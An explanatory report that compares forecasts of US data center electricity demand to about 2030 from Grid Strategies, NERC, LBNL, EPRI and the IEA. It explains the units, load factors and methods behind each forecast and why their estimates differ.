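# How Grid Strategies' load forecasts compare with data center projections from Berkeley Lab, EPRI, the IEA and NERC

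## What the five organizations forecast, and in what units

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computer servers and the storage, networking and cooling equipment they need. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. Several organizations forecast how much data centers' electricity use will rise by about 2030.

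The five organizations are Grid Strategies, a consultancy; the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a regulator; Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL); the research institute EPRI; and the International Energy Agency (IEA). Their forecasts seem to disagree, partly because the organizations measure different things. Grid Strategies and NERC add up the demand that utilities expect from all their customers, including data centers. LBNL, EPRI and the IEA estimate demand from data centers alone, based on equipment sold or facilities planned. Some forecasts are in gigawatts, a measure of power, and others are in terawatt-hours, a measure of energy.

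### Why US demand forecasts drew attention

US electricity use barely grew for about two decades. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), a Grid Strategies report, gives the average annual growth for each decade. Growth was 8.5% in the 1950s, as households bought new appliances, and 7.4% in the 1960s, as air conditioning spread. It then fell to 4.2% in the 1970s, 3.0% in the 1980s, 2.4% in the 1990s, 0.8% in the 2000s and 0.2% in the 2010s, as LED lighting replaced older bulbs. S&P Global's *US National Power Demand Study* (2025) also shows near-stagnation. The clean-energy trade association that commissioned that study has an interest in growth, but nobody seriously disputes the flat years.

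A utility whose sales grow by 0.2% a year can misjudge the next five years without much harm. Forecasting errors became more harmful when utilities began to raise their forecasts. In December 2023 Grid Strategies published *The Era of Flat Power Demand is Over*. News coverage treated it as the first study to clearly identify the shift to faster growth, according to the company's own web page, *Load Growth Forecast Reports*. By September 2026 the US Energy Information Administration expected data centers and new manufacturing to increase national electricity use in both 2026 and 2027, as Walton (2026) reported in *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*.

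Forecasting demand too high or too low now costs more. When supply runs short, prices jump. PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, buys generating capacity in advance through auctions. Its auction for 2025/26 cost consumers $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion in the previous one, and Wilson and colleagues attribute the rise to supply shortages. New plants take time to relieve a shortage. In March 2026, NERC's chief executive, James Robb, cited a median of about 33 months between a connection agreement and commercial operation (Robb 2026, *Testimony of James B. Robb*).

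If utilities build for data centers that never arrive, the remaining customers may have to pay for the idle equipment. Some utilities now guard against this in their contracts. Indiana Michigan Power, for example, requires new customers of 70 megawatts (MW) or more to pay for at least 80% of their contracted capacity or earlier peak for a minimum of 12 years.

The forecasts are also harder to make than they used to be. Utilities predict demand from homes and small businesses by applying statistical methods to long records. Those methods don't work for many large loads, which are single customers big enough to forecast individually. Utilities and states that set special terms for such customers typically apply them starting at a threshold between 20 and 100 MW. In *Forecasting for Large Loads*, Wilson and Meyer (2025) point to the lack of historical data on many of these facilities and to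 how quickly their technology changes. An estimate made outside the utilities from other evidence is therefore a useful check.

### Who makes the forecasts, and for whom

**Grid Strategies** is a consultancy that works on the US power sector. No law requires it to forecast demand, and the Connected Grid Initiative has sponsored its annual report since 2023. The company adds up others' forecasts, mostly from Form 714, a yearly filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). In it, each utility or grid operator reports the demand it expects in its planning area, the territory for which it forecasts. Wilson and colleagues use the national total, called the aggregated utility forecast, to argue for more transmission lines, more generation and better forecasting.

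**NERC** writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in most of North America. In the United States, Section 215 of the Federal Power Act gives it this authority, under FERC's oversight, and requires it to assess the grid periodically. Most of its funding comes from charges on the companies that supply electricity to customers. NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), or LTRA, compares expected demand with expected supply over ten years in 23 areas to find where power could run short. The demand forecast it uses comes from utilities and system planners.

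**LBNL** is a US Department of Energy national laboratory in California. In the Energy Act of 2020, Congress directed the department to examine the energy use of data centers, and LBNL carried out the study, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). LBNL published the study in December 2024. The department also supported the June 2026 update, which Smith and colleagues wrote to inform the data center industry and others with a stake in it.

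**EPRI**, originally the Electric Power Research Institute, is a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry and is funded mainly by utilities. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) sets out its three current scenarios, which differ in how many of the projects now under construction or planned will be running by 2030 (EPRI, *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, 2026). EPRI uses the scenarios to work out which power plants the country would build to meet the demand, and how that mix would change if data center companies bought their power differently.

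**The IEA** is an intergovernmental body that advises its member governments on energy policy and gets most of its budget from them. It publishes global projections in which data centers are one of many sources of demand. It also gives separate results for the United States, which Latitude Media compared with Grid Strategies' total.

### Power, energy and load factor

Peak demand is the highest power a system must supply at one moment, measured in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), enough for about 800,000 US homes by the Congressional Research Service's rule of thumb. Planners watch the peak because power plants and lines have to be big enough for the hour of highest demand each year.

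NERC's peak demand forecast is the highest hourly load expected each summer and winter under normal weather, with even odds that the actual peak will be higher or lower. The forecast accounts for energy efficiency programs but does not subtract the cuts that grid operators can order from customers under contract. Some areas report their utilities' highest combined load in any one hour, while others add up each utility's separate peak, which gives a total at least as large. Areas also peak at different times, so adding their peaks to get a national or continental figure probably gives a total somewhat higher than the actual load in any hour.

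Electricity use is the energy consumed over a year, measured in terawatt-hours. Two systems with the same peak can differ widely in use, because one may run near its peak all year while the other reaches it only on a few hot afternoons. Load factor is average power divided by peak power over a year. It is about 60% for the US system and higher for data centers, which run day and night. Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies cite a load factor of 82% for large data centers on Dominion's system in Virginia in 2024, and report that Duke Energy plans on 80% for new large loads. They suspect that some utilities assume values close to 100%, which they call unrealistic.

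The conversion follows from the number of hours in a year. There are 8,760 of them, so a load of 1 GW that never varied would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh. For a load that does vary:

TWh per year = GW × 8.76 × load factor

A data center load with a 1 GW peak therefore uses about 7.0 TWh a year at an 80% load factor (1 × 8.76 × 0.8) and 4.4 TWh at 50%. The same formula can convert annual energy use to peak demand. US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, an average draw of about 22 GW, which implies a peak of about 27 GW at an 80% load factor and 44 GW at 50%.

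The 80% and 50% figures are both in use, but they usually compare average draw with different maximums. The 80% figure compares a data center's average draw with the peak it actually reaches. The 50% figure is Smith and colleagues' estimate of how much of their interconnection capacity data centers use on average. That capacity is the maximum power a data center asks the utility to make available at its grid connection, including design margins. Owners ask for far more than they draw on average because they need backup equipment and room for maintenance. Smith and colleagues add that the 50% figure is poorly documented and that the industry is working to raise utilization. If the 50% figure is right, applying an 80% load factor to a list of connection requests overstates annual energy by 60%.

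A third unit is the gigawatt of IT capacity, which EPRI (2026) uses to map data center growth. IT capacity is the rated power of the computing equipment, without cooling and other loads. Analysts convert it to the power of the whole facility using power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total energy use divided by that of its computing equipment. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a small data center that uses half its power for computing and half for cooling and power supply, which makes its PUE 2. Large facilities have lower PUEs, but their computing equipment still accounts for only part of the load.

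None of these quantities can be converted directly into the others. Smith (2025), presenting results from LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, warned that the capacity figures the industry often quotes may not match a facility's peak load, the peak consumption of its IT equipment, or any other value that can be converted to energy. LBNL reports mainly in terawatt-hours.

Data center share is the percentage of total electricity use that goes to data centers. A projected share depends on forecasts of both data center use and total use, so two organizations can report different shares even if they agree on data center use. For example, 500 TWh is 10% of a national total of 5,000 TWh but 11.1% of a total of 4,500 TWh. Smith and colleagues take their total for 2030 from NERC's LTRA, so LBNL's shares for that year also depend on NERC's forecast of all other demand.

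### What each projection covers

| | Territory | Horizon | Load covered | Main units | Cryptocurrency mining | On-site generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid Strategies | United States | 2025–2030 | All | GW of summer peak; also TWh | In, rarely separable | Varies by utility; PacifiCorp leaves out self-supplied data centers |
| NERC | Continental US, Canada, northern Baja California | 2026–2035 | All | GW of summer and winter peak; also TWh | In | Demand is net of small distributed generators |
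| LBNL | United States | To 2030 | Data centers only | TWh | Out | Use counts, whatever the source of power |
| EPRI | United States, by state | To 2030 | Data centers only | GW of IT capacity; share of US electricity | In | Follows facility capacity, so own supply should not lower it |
| IEA | World, with US results | To 2030, with scenarios to 2035 | Data centers only | TWh | Out; a separate category | Use counts, whatever the source of power |

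The difference in territory is the easiest to correct, because NERC publishes its data by area and a reader can exclude the Canadian and Mexican areas. The age of the data is harder to adjust for. NERC collected its forecasts in July 2025 and made some updates before publication, while Smith and colleagues used chip shipment data available through November 2025. They compare their projection with the IEA's, which dates from early 2025.

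Forecasters differ on whether to count cryptocurrency miners, which run warehouses of specialized computers to earn digital coins, as data centers. Smith and colleagues at LBNL leave them out. EPRI counts them, as it did in *Powering Data Centers* (2024), so its estimate for a given year should be higher than LBNL's even if the two agreed on everything else. The utility forecasts can't be cleanly adjusted for this difference, because although some utilities list mining separately, too few do for Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies to give a national figure. Usage varies even within NERC. Robb included cryptocurrency among data centers in his testimony, but a chart of large loads in Texas in the LTRA shows mining and data centers as separate categories.

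On-site generation could matter more. Only 9% of the planned data centers that the research firm Wood Mackenzie tracks include their own power plants, but those projects account for a third of the planned capacity, according to Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies. A utility has little reason to forecast demand it does not expect to serve. PacifiCorp, which supplies power in several western states, has dropped new data centers from its forecasts because it expects them to supply their own power. NERC's definition of demand subtracts the effect of distributed resources such as rooftop solar panels, so a data center that generated some of its power behind the meter would presumably count only for the power it drew from the grid.

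LBNL counts servers, which use the same electricity whoever supplies it. A data center that builds its own gas plant therefore adds to LBNL's total but can be missing from Grid Strategies'. Smith and colleagues note that some data centers may not connect to the grid at all, and they treat the question of who generates the power as outside their scope. The IEA's total should also include these data centers, since Smith and colleagues describe its method as broadly consistent with their own.

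## Adding up utility forecasts: Grid Strategies and NERC

Grid Strategies published its latest total of utilities' forecasts on November 18, 2025. NERC released its latest LTRA on January 29, 2026, according to Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. Neither organization appears to have issued a 2026 edition by early December 2026, so both totals reflect what utilities expected in 2025.

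### How Grid Strategies reaches 166 GW

Grid Strategies' staff start with the load forecasts that 66 planning areas file with FERC on Form 714 and check them for mistakes. Some planning areas report figures in the wrong units, and Wilson and colleagues at Grid Strategies say FERC does not appear to check the forecasts for accuracy.

The staff then remove overlaps. Some planning areas lie inside others, so the same customers can appear in both a small utility's filing and the surrounding grid operator's. FERC publishes no national total that corrects for this double counting, and the staff use their own judgment about which filings to leave out.

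Some forecasts are out of date by the time FERC publishes them. If a planning area has since released a newer one, Grid Strategies uses it, even if it still awaits a formal vote. The 2025 edition includes one such update, for the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for a strip of the central United States from North Dakota to northern Texas. SPP's draft transmission plan of October 2025 raised its expected 2030 summer peak from 66.3 GW to 82.0 GW. This update increases the forecast growth in the national summer peak from about 150 GW to the headline figure of 166 GW, which is the rise from 829 GW in 2025 to 995 GW in 2030.

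Grid Strategies leads with its summer forecast because the national peak is higher then. The winter peak is forecast to grow by 159 GW, from 720 GW to 879 GW. This figure excludes updates because they rarely distinguish between seasons. Based on the filings alone, utilities expect slightly more growth in winter than in summer.

To split the growth by cause, Wilson and colleagues use the forecast documents that utilities publish separately. For about 90% of national load, these documents gave usable detail or enough information to infer it. They attribute about 90 GW to data centers, 30 GW to manufacturing and other industry, 10 GW to oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW to everything else, including electric vehicles and heating. These rounded figures add up to 160 GW. The 90 GW figure depends much more on the analysts' judgment than the 166 GW figure does, because no utility files it in that form.

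### How the forecast grew

According to the 2025 report, utilities' 2022 filings projected 24 GW of growth between 2025 and 2030. That projection rose to 38 GW in their 2023 filings and 64 GW in their 2024 filings, before the jump to 166 GW.

The jump from 64 GW to 166 GW overstates the increase because only the 166 GW figure includes an update. Newer utility forecasts added 61 GW to the 2024 filings, bringing expected growth for 2024–2029 to 127 GW. RTO Insider's *Grid Strategies’ 5-year Demand Growth Forecast Rises* gives 128 GW, or 15.8% growth. The five-year forecast rose by about 30% when updates are counted in both years, and more than doubled, from 64 GW to 150 GW, on the filings alone.

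Most of the growth is in a few places. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, expects 53 GW, almost a third of the national total. PJM expects 30 GW and SPP 24 GW. The table also shows the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South, and the California Independent System Operator (CAISO). The last column gives the result of applying the load factor formula to each area's growth.

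| Area | Growth in summer peak, 2025–2030 (GW) | Growth in peak (%) | Growth in annual use (TWh) | Implied load factor of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 53.2 | 62 | 498 | 107% |
| PJM | 29.7 | 19 | 267 | 103% |
| SPP (updated) | 24.2 | 42 | 205 | 97% |
| MISO | 15.6 | 12 | 105 | 77% |
| Georgia Power | 8.0 | 45 | 64 | 91% |
| CAISO | 6.8 | 15 | 54 | 91% |
| All others | 28.5 | 8 | 200 | 80% |
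| United States | 166.0 | 20 | 1,394 | 96% |

### Two totals for electricity use

The 2025 report gives two figures for growth in electricity use from 2025 to 2030. One is 29%, from 4,335 TWh to 5,591 TWh. The other is 32%, to 5,729 TWh, because it includes the 138 TWh that Grid Strategies added for the SPP update. One of the report's tables mixes the two, with a 2030 total of 5,591 TWh beside growth of 1,394 TWh, which belongs with the 5,729 TWh total.

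The choice of total changes the load factor of the new demand only slightly. With the SPP update included, growth of 1,394 TWh in energy and 166 GW in peak demand implies a load factor of 96%, the figure Wilson and colleagues give. Without the update, 1,256 TWh and 150 GW imply 95%. Using 1,256 TWh with 166 GW gives 86%, which is closer to what large data centers achieve, but that calculation removes the update from the energy and leaves it in the peak.

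The high load factor comes mostly from the filings, especially from ERCOT and PJM, where the growth implies a load factor above 100%. Growth can exceed 100%, unlike a single customer's load factor, if people use more electricity at hours when the system is not at its peak. In New York, for example, electric heating raises winter use without adding to the summer peak, and the implied figure is 150%. The unrealistic load factors that Wilson and colleagues suspect in some large-load forecasts may also contribute. The SPP update may be an example, since using 138 TWh with 15.7 GW of added load would require that load to run at full power all year.

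If all 166 GW ran at an 80% load factor, it would use about 1,160 TWh a year, about 230 TWh less than the report's larger figure. The forecast of annual use therefore seems less reliable than the forecast of peak demand.

### How NERC compiles its assessment

NERC collects its own data through six regional organizations, which oversee reliability in different parts of the continent and submit a forecast for each of the 23 areas in the LTRA. In PJM, Texas and New York, the grid operator makes the forecast, while in MISO and SPP it comes from the utilities that serve customers. Planners and engineers from across the industry review the submissions.

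NERC's area tables show how much a forecast can depend on large loads. In the Southwest area, which covers Arizona, New Mexico and most of Nevada, peak demand rises from 37.4 GW in 2026 to 43.6 GW in 2030 and 48.0 GW in 2035. The forecast includes 9.4 GW of new large loads through 2035, equal to almost 90% of the increase.

NERC expects the summer peak across all 23 areas to grow by 224 GW over ten years, up from 132 GW in the 2024 edition. It expects the winter peak to grow by 245 GW, up from 149 GW. NERC's slides give the ten-year summer growth forecasts from earlier editions, which rise every year, as Grid Strategies' forecasts do.

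| Year of forecast | Grid Strategies: US growth, 2025–2030 (GW) | NERC: North American growth over ten years (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 55 |
| 2023 | 38 | 80 |
| 2024 | 64 | 132 |
| 2025 | 166 (150 without the SPP update) | 224 |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because NERC's includes Canada and a small part of Mexico and covers twice as many years. Utility Dive reported that 224 GW is 24% of the 2025 peak, which implies a peak of roughly 930 GW that year, about 100 GW above Grid Strategies' figure for the United States. Calculating US growth to 2030 would require adding up NERC's tables for the US areas.

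The Grid Strategies and NERC forecasts can be partly compared for Texas. Grid Strategies forecasts that ERCOT's peak will grow by 53 GW by 2030. According to *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026), NERC's assessment projects 59 GW of growth in ERCOT through 2035. The two figures are compatible if most of the growth comes before 2030.

Even a close match for the whole country would be weak evidence that either forecast is right. ERCOT and PJM, which account for half of Grid Strategies' growth, also supply the forecasts for their areas in the LTRA. If ERCOT expects 10 GW too much, both totals are likely to be 10 GW too high. Agreement would mainly show that both organizations had added correctly and not counted overlapping areas twice. Brooks and colleagues, who work at Grid Strategies, treat the data as interchangeable and use the company's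 90 GW as the US data center growth in the LTRA.

### How utility forecasts go wrong

In December 2025 the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit association of grid engineers and planners, published Wilson and Meyer's report on large-load forecasting. Wilson and colleagues had outlined its approach a month earlier. To forecast large loads, a utility has to estimate five things:

- the share of projects that will open
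- the peak load each will reach
- the date each will open
- how fast its load will rise after that
- its load factor

Using all five is the report's first recommendation, according to slides that Wilson prepared for the state energy officials' association, NASEO.

Errors in these estimates multiply. Suppose developers ask a utility for 1,000 MW, and every request is real. If half of the projects open and use half the power requested for them, their demand will eventually peak at 250 MW. If they have reached 60% of that by 2030, the right forecast for that year is 150 MW. A utility that forecast the full 1,000 MW would overstate demand by a factor of almost seven.

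Some requests are duplicates, because developers secure more sites than they intend to build on, often in different territories. Each utility sees only its own part of a developer's plans, so adding the forecasts together can count one data center several times. Brooks and colleagues think this is especially likely for cryptocurrency mines, which owners can move from site to site. Georgia Power tries to correct for duplication with a model that allows for the chance that a customer will choose another utility, abandon the project or use less power than expected.

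Utilities may also have a reason to forecast high. Regulators let many of them earn a return on the plants and lines they build, and a higher forecast helps justify building more. Brooks and colleagues list this incentive among the reasons for doubt but do not measure its effect. It can't fully explain high forecasts, because grid operators such as ERCOT and PJM earn no such return, although they rely on data from companies that do.

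ERCOT has made the largest known correction, cutting 62 GW from the 2030 forecasts that Texas transmission companies sent it. According to NERC, ERCOT reduces the requested load of new data centers by almost half, because existing sites have drawn far less power in early operation than they requested. It also removes most new large loads that have not yet signed a contract for transmission service, and moves opening dates back to allow for typical delays. Without the correction, ERCOT's 2030 peak would be about 201 GW instead of 139 GW, and its five-year growth would be about 115 GW instead of 53 GW.

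Even the reduced forecast may be more than Texas can supply. Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* that Ascend Analytics, which sells forecasting services to the power industry, expects more than 80% of the new large loads seeking a connection to lack matching generation by 2030. Across the country, only a few utility forecasts account for limits on generation and transmission, according to Wilson and colleagues.

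Independent errors in utilities' forecasts tend to cancel out in a national total, but errors from a shared assumption, such as how many data centers will open, do not. Wilson and colleagues warn of such shared errors and estimate that the utilities' forecasts of data center growth are about 25 GW too high.

Utilities have also forecast too low. In 2022 they expected the national peak to grow by 18 GW by 2025, from 804 GW to 822 GW. In their 2025 filings they forecast a peak of 829 GW for that year, which makes the growth 25 GW. Wilson and colleagues call the 25 GW actual growth, but it too comes from a forecast. The comparison also covers a period before most of the expected data centers were due to open, so it is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2030 are.

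### Grid Strategies' review of the LTRA

Grid Strategies had a preliminary critique, *A preliminary review of seasonal capacity supply* (Brooks, 2026), ready four days after NERC released the LTRA. The full review by Brooks and colleagues followed on March 5, 2026. Earthjustice, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund commissioned it. These groups have an interest in the result because they campaign against fossil-fuel plants, and a forecast of shortages is an argument for keeping such plants open.

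Brooks and colleagues agree with NERC that the margin between supply and demand is shrinking, but they call the LTRA too pessimistic. One of their main objections is that NERC applies a looser test to demand than to supply. NERC counts a data center once the project has made the commitments needed to prompt grid planning studies, but they write that it counts a power plant only after the developer has completed those studies and signed an interconnection agreement.

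This objection largely holds, though it overstates how strict NERC is with power plants. Tier 1, the class of planned generators NERC counts, also includes plants under construction, plants with an approved contract to sell their power and, in some states, plants in a utility's long-term resource plan. But a generator that has only completed a feasibility or system impact study is normally in Tier 2, which NERC leaves out of its main measure of supply, while a data center at a similar stage can count toward demand.

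NERC argues that utilities base their forecasts on the connection process and agreements with customers, and leave out speculative projects. It therefore expects its forecasts to be more conservative than those from the technology industry or research organizations. But Wilson and colleagues found that the utilities' total for US data centers was higher than market analysts' estimates.

The evidence better supports being strict about supply. In its 2024 edition, NERC expected solar plants to provide 101 GW at the 2025 peak, but they provided 75 GW. In the LBNL connection data that Brooks and colleagues use, developers had withdrawn between 64% and 85% of the generator requests made from 2000 to 2019, depending on the region. Because NERC's role includes warning of blackouts, it has good reason to leave out plants that may never be built. It could also reasonably include data centers that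 may never open, if it presented the result as a cautious case. But NERC describes its demand forecasts as midpoints, so they should discount uncertain data centers much as ERCOT does.

Brooks and colleagues also test a lower demand scenario, cutting data center growth to 2030 by two-thirds. Every region then has enough capacity for its summer peak and reserves. They base half of the cut, a third of the growth, on forecasts of chip supply, although the 25 GW gap behind it is about 28% of 90 GW. The other half assumes that data centers will run their own generators or batteries when the grid is at its peak. That would reduce the capacity the grid needs but not the data centers' electricity use.

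NERC already makes a similar assumption for Texas in the LTRA. A 2025 state law lets ERCOT order large loads to cut their use in an emergency, and NERC includes 50 GW of additional demand response in the state's forecast by 2035, compared with 59 GW of load growth. No other area's forecast includes anything comparable. Brooks and colleagues argue that similar rules elsewhere could offset much of the expected growth in peak demand.

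NERC had acknowledged in the LTRA that demand could be lower. ERCOT and PJM both revised their forecasts after NERC collected its data, and the revisions indicate that some large projects have slowed or not materialized in the near term, while requests for later years keep rising. Two months earlier, Wilson and colleagues had expected PJM's revisions to add as much as 27 GW to its forecast for 2030.

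## Counting chips and projects: LBNL, the IEA and EPRI

LBNL and the IEA base their estimates on forecasts of server sales, while EPRI bases its estimates on the data centers that developers are building or planning. A forecast based on server sales can be too high if the grid can't power enough new sites to house the servers, and one based on projects can be too high if there aren't enough chips to fill the buildings.

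### How LBNL's model works

Smith and colleagues first work out how many servers are running in a given year by taking the previous year's number, adding new shipments and subtracting the servers that retire. Each type of server has a fixed lifetime. Servers with a five-year lifetime that ship in 2025, for example, retire in 2030.

Next they estimate the average power that each type draws. A server draws more when it is working than when it is idle, so they weight the two by utilization, the average share of its computing capability in use over the year:

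average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

If an AI server draws 8 kilowatts (kW) when working and 2 kW when idle, its average draw at 20% utilization is 3.2 kW, and half of that comes from idle time.

Multiplying the average power by the number of servers and by 8,760 hours gives the servers' annual electricity use. Smith and colleagues add storage and networking equipment, then multiply the total by PUE to include cooling and power supply losses. They expect the national average PUE to fall from 1.45 in 2024 to 1.36 in 2030 as more computing moves to efficient, liquid-cooled facilities.

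Most of the shipment data come from IDC, a market research firm. Its forecasts, which LBNL extends by a year, show annual server shipments rising from 5.9 million in 2024 to 10.6 million in 2030. Shipments of AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculations for AI, are forecast to rise from about 7 million to 19 million. Almost three quarters of the accelerators shipped in 2024 were graphics processing units (GPUs). The rest were application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), custom chips that companies such as Google and Meta design for their own use. According to these forecasts, almost 19 million servers with accelerators will be running in 2030, up from 4.2 million in 2024.

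### LBNL's results and how they changed

In its December 2024 report, LBNL estimated that US data centers used 176 TWh in 2023 and projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of US electricity. If data centers draw 50% of their capacity on average, that range corresponds to 74 to 132 GW. The report gave no central estimate. LBNL set every uncertain input to its lowest value for one end of the range and to its highest for the other, so both ends were unlikely.

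In the June 2026 update by Smith and colleagues, the central estimate, called the Reference Case, is 649 TWh in 2030. Use grows by 22% in 2025, 29% in 2026 and about 21% a year after that. Four other scenarios each change one part of the model, and two more combine the extremes, as the 2024 report did.

| LBNL scenario | What changes | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
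| Reference Case | | 649 | 11.8% |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and ASICs | 578 | 10.5% |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 | 10.7% |
| High ASIC | 15% more ASICs | 664 | 12.1% |
| High Inference Energy | Idle power and utilization of AI servers rise | 782 | 14.2% |
| All low values | | 521 | 9.5% |
| All high values | | 843 | 15.3% |

The largest single change comes from inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer users' requests. In the Reference Case, inference servers reach 20% utilization by 2030 and draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh. In the example above, the server's average draw would rise from 3.2 to 4.5 kW.

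There is little evidence for these inputs. The 20% idle figure comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed it. But other experts told LBNL that operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster, and that idle power could then reach 50% of rated power, which is higher than any of the scenarios assumes. At 50%, the server in the example would average 5.6 kW, so if those experts are right, actual use could exceed the 843 TWh at the top of LBNL's range. Several experts agreed that inference servers are often underused because companies buy enough of them for the busiest hours, but LBNL found no measurements to confirm a typical utilization level.

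LBNL's new central estimate for 2028 is 464 TWh, close to the middle of its 2024 range, even though the inputs changed a great deal. IDC has cut its forecasts of GPU and ASIC shipments in 2030 by as much as half, partly because it changed the unit it counts. LBNL also halved its utilization figure for inference, from 40% to 20%. However, newer chips draw more power, and the update counts ASICs, which the earlier report left out. These changes roughly offset each other, but the next round of changes may not, so the match for 2028 is little evidence of how reliable the 2030 forecast is.

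### What LBNL's model would miss

LBNL doesn't model changes in grid power availability, supply chains or regulation that could limit data center construction, because Smith and colleagues think quantifying them would require speculation. IDC's forecast does reflect the current shortage of chip production. But if a company buys servers and can't get power for them, LBNL's model still counts them as running.

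The forecasts also become less certain beyond the six months to two years that existing orders cover, and most of the growth to 2030 comes after that.

LBNL probably counts some servers that are outside the United States. IDC has no separate US figure for ASICs, so LBNL assigns all global shipments to the United States, although Google runs some of its chips in Asia and Europe. The error is unlikely to be large. Since 15% more ASICs add 15 TWh, ASICs account for roughly 100 TWh in total, and if a fifth of them were abroad, LBNL's estimate would be about 20 TWh too high.

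### The IEA's projections

The IEA also starts with industry projections of server shipments, but it takes limits on supply into account. Its *Energy demand from AI*, part of its April 2025 report on energy and AI, has a Base Case in which data centers worldwide use 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024. US use rises by about 240 TWh, or 130%, which implies a total of about 425 TWh in 2030.

Three alternative cases show how much depends on supply limits and on demand for AI. The IEA gives their results for the whole world in 2035, when the Base Case reaches almost 1,200 TWh:

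- In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster, supply chains hold up better and data centers are more flexible about where they locate and how they get power. Use exceeds 1,700 TWh.
- In the High Efficiency Case, software, hardware and buildings improve faster, and the same computing takes about 970 TWh.
- In the Headwinds Case, slower adoption of AI, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains hold back construction, and use levels off at around 700 TWh.

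The IEA's high case is therefore about two and a half times its low one. This spread is wider than LBNL's, as expected for a date five years later. The IEA also varies how much AI people use and how fast companies can build, while LBNL varies only the equipment and how heavily it is used.

A year later the IEA barely changed its projection. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030. Five large technology companies had raised their capital spending to more than $400 billion a year, and developers had announced many more projects, but the IEA stayed close to its earlier projection because shortages had also worsened. High-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, had run short over the previous six months, and the IEA expected the shortage to last at least until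 the end of 2027. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), also lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks.

Other forecasters still cite the April 2025 figure of about 425 TWh for the United States, and later IEA statements are consistent with it. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in US electricity demand in 2025, according to Energy Connects' *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says*. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that total US electricity use will rise by close to 2% a year through 2030, which is roughly 450 TWh over five years on a total of about 4,300 TWh. If data centers continued to account for half of the growth, they would add about 225 TWh, close to the 240 TWh originally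 projected.

### Why the IEA is lower than LBNL

Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between 649 TWh and the IEA's figure to different assumptions about shipments. The earlier date of the IEA's report can't fully explain the gap, because the IEA kept nearly the same world total in April 2026, after seeing the same boom in orders and construction.

LBNL's projection for the United States is inconsistent with the IEA's projection for the world. In the IEA's 2025 figures, data centers would use about 280 TWh in China and about 110 TWh in Europe in 2030. Adding LBNL's 649 TWh for the United States gives about 1,040 TWh, which exceeds the IEA's April 2026 world total of 950 TWh before counting any other country. Either LBNL overestimates how many servers will be running in the United States, or the IEA underestimates how many will be running worldwide.

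The allowance for delays is a likely cause, though *Energy demand from AI* gives no separate figure for it. If the IEA has made it too large, the projection will be too low. Developers are already trying to avoid the wait for grid connections by building gas plants at their sites, and Kauf puts the US pipeline of such projects at 47 GW. Satellite images show that work has started on about a fifth of the projects. The IEA thinks that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power may supply data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, but it doubts that building on-site plants is generally faster, since gas turbines are scarce too.

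### EPRI's growth rates of 2024

EPRI has changed its method since 2024. *Powering Intelligence* (May 2024) applied four growth rates to an estimate of 152 TWh for 2023.

| Annual growth | Where the rate came from | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | Statista's projection of the industry's financial growth, made before ChatGPT | 196 | 4.6% |
| 5% | An expert assessment for EPRI | 214 | 5.0% |
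| 10% | A McKinsey estimate and a second expert assessment | 296 | 6.8% |
| 15% | An expert assessment with rapid growth in AI and limited efficiency gains | 404 | 9.1% |

This method does not include a count of servers or buildings, so its accuracy depends on the growth rates. The lowest rate was already out of date when EPRI used it, because it predated the release of ChatGPT, which set off the AI boom.

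In October 2024 EPRI raised the rates to 6%, 12% and 18%, which put data centers at 5% to 11% of US electricity in 2030. Applied to the same 152 TWh, those rates give about 230 to 485 TWh. EPRI chose not to use developers' applications to utilities because it thought duplicate and speculative projects would probably make any forecast based on them an upper bound.

### EPRI's project pipeline of 2026

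The February 2026 scenarios do start from projects, which EPRI sorts by how far along they are. EPRI then assumes that a certain share of each group will be operating by 2030.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects under construction | Most | All | All |
| Projects in advanced planning | 25% | 75% | All |
| Projects in early planning | None | 10% | 30% |
| Share of US electricity in 2030 | 9% | 13% | 17% |
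| Use in 2030 (TWh) | 380 | about 575 | 790 |

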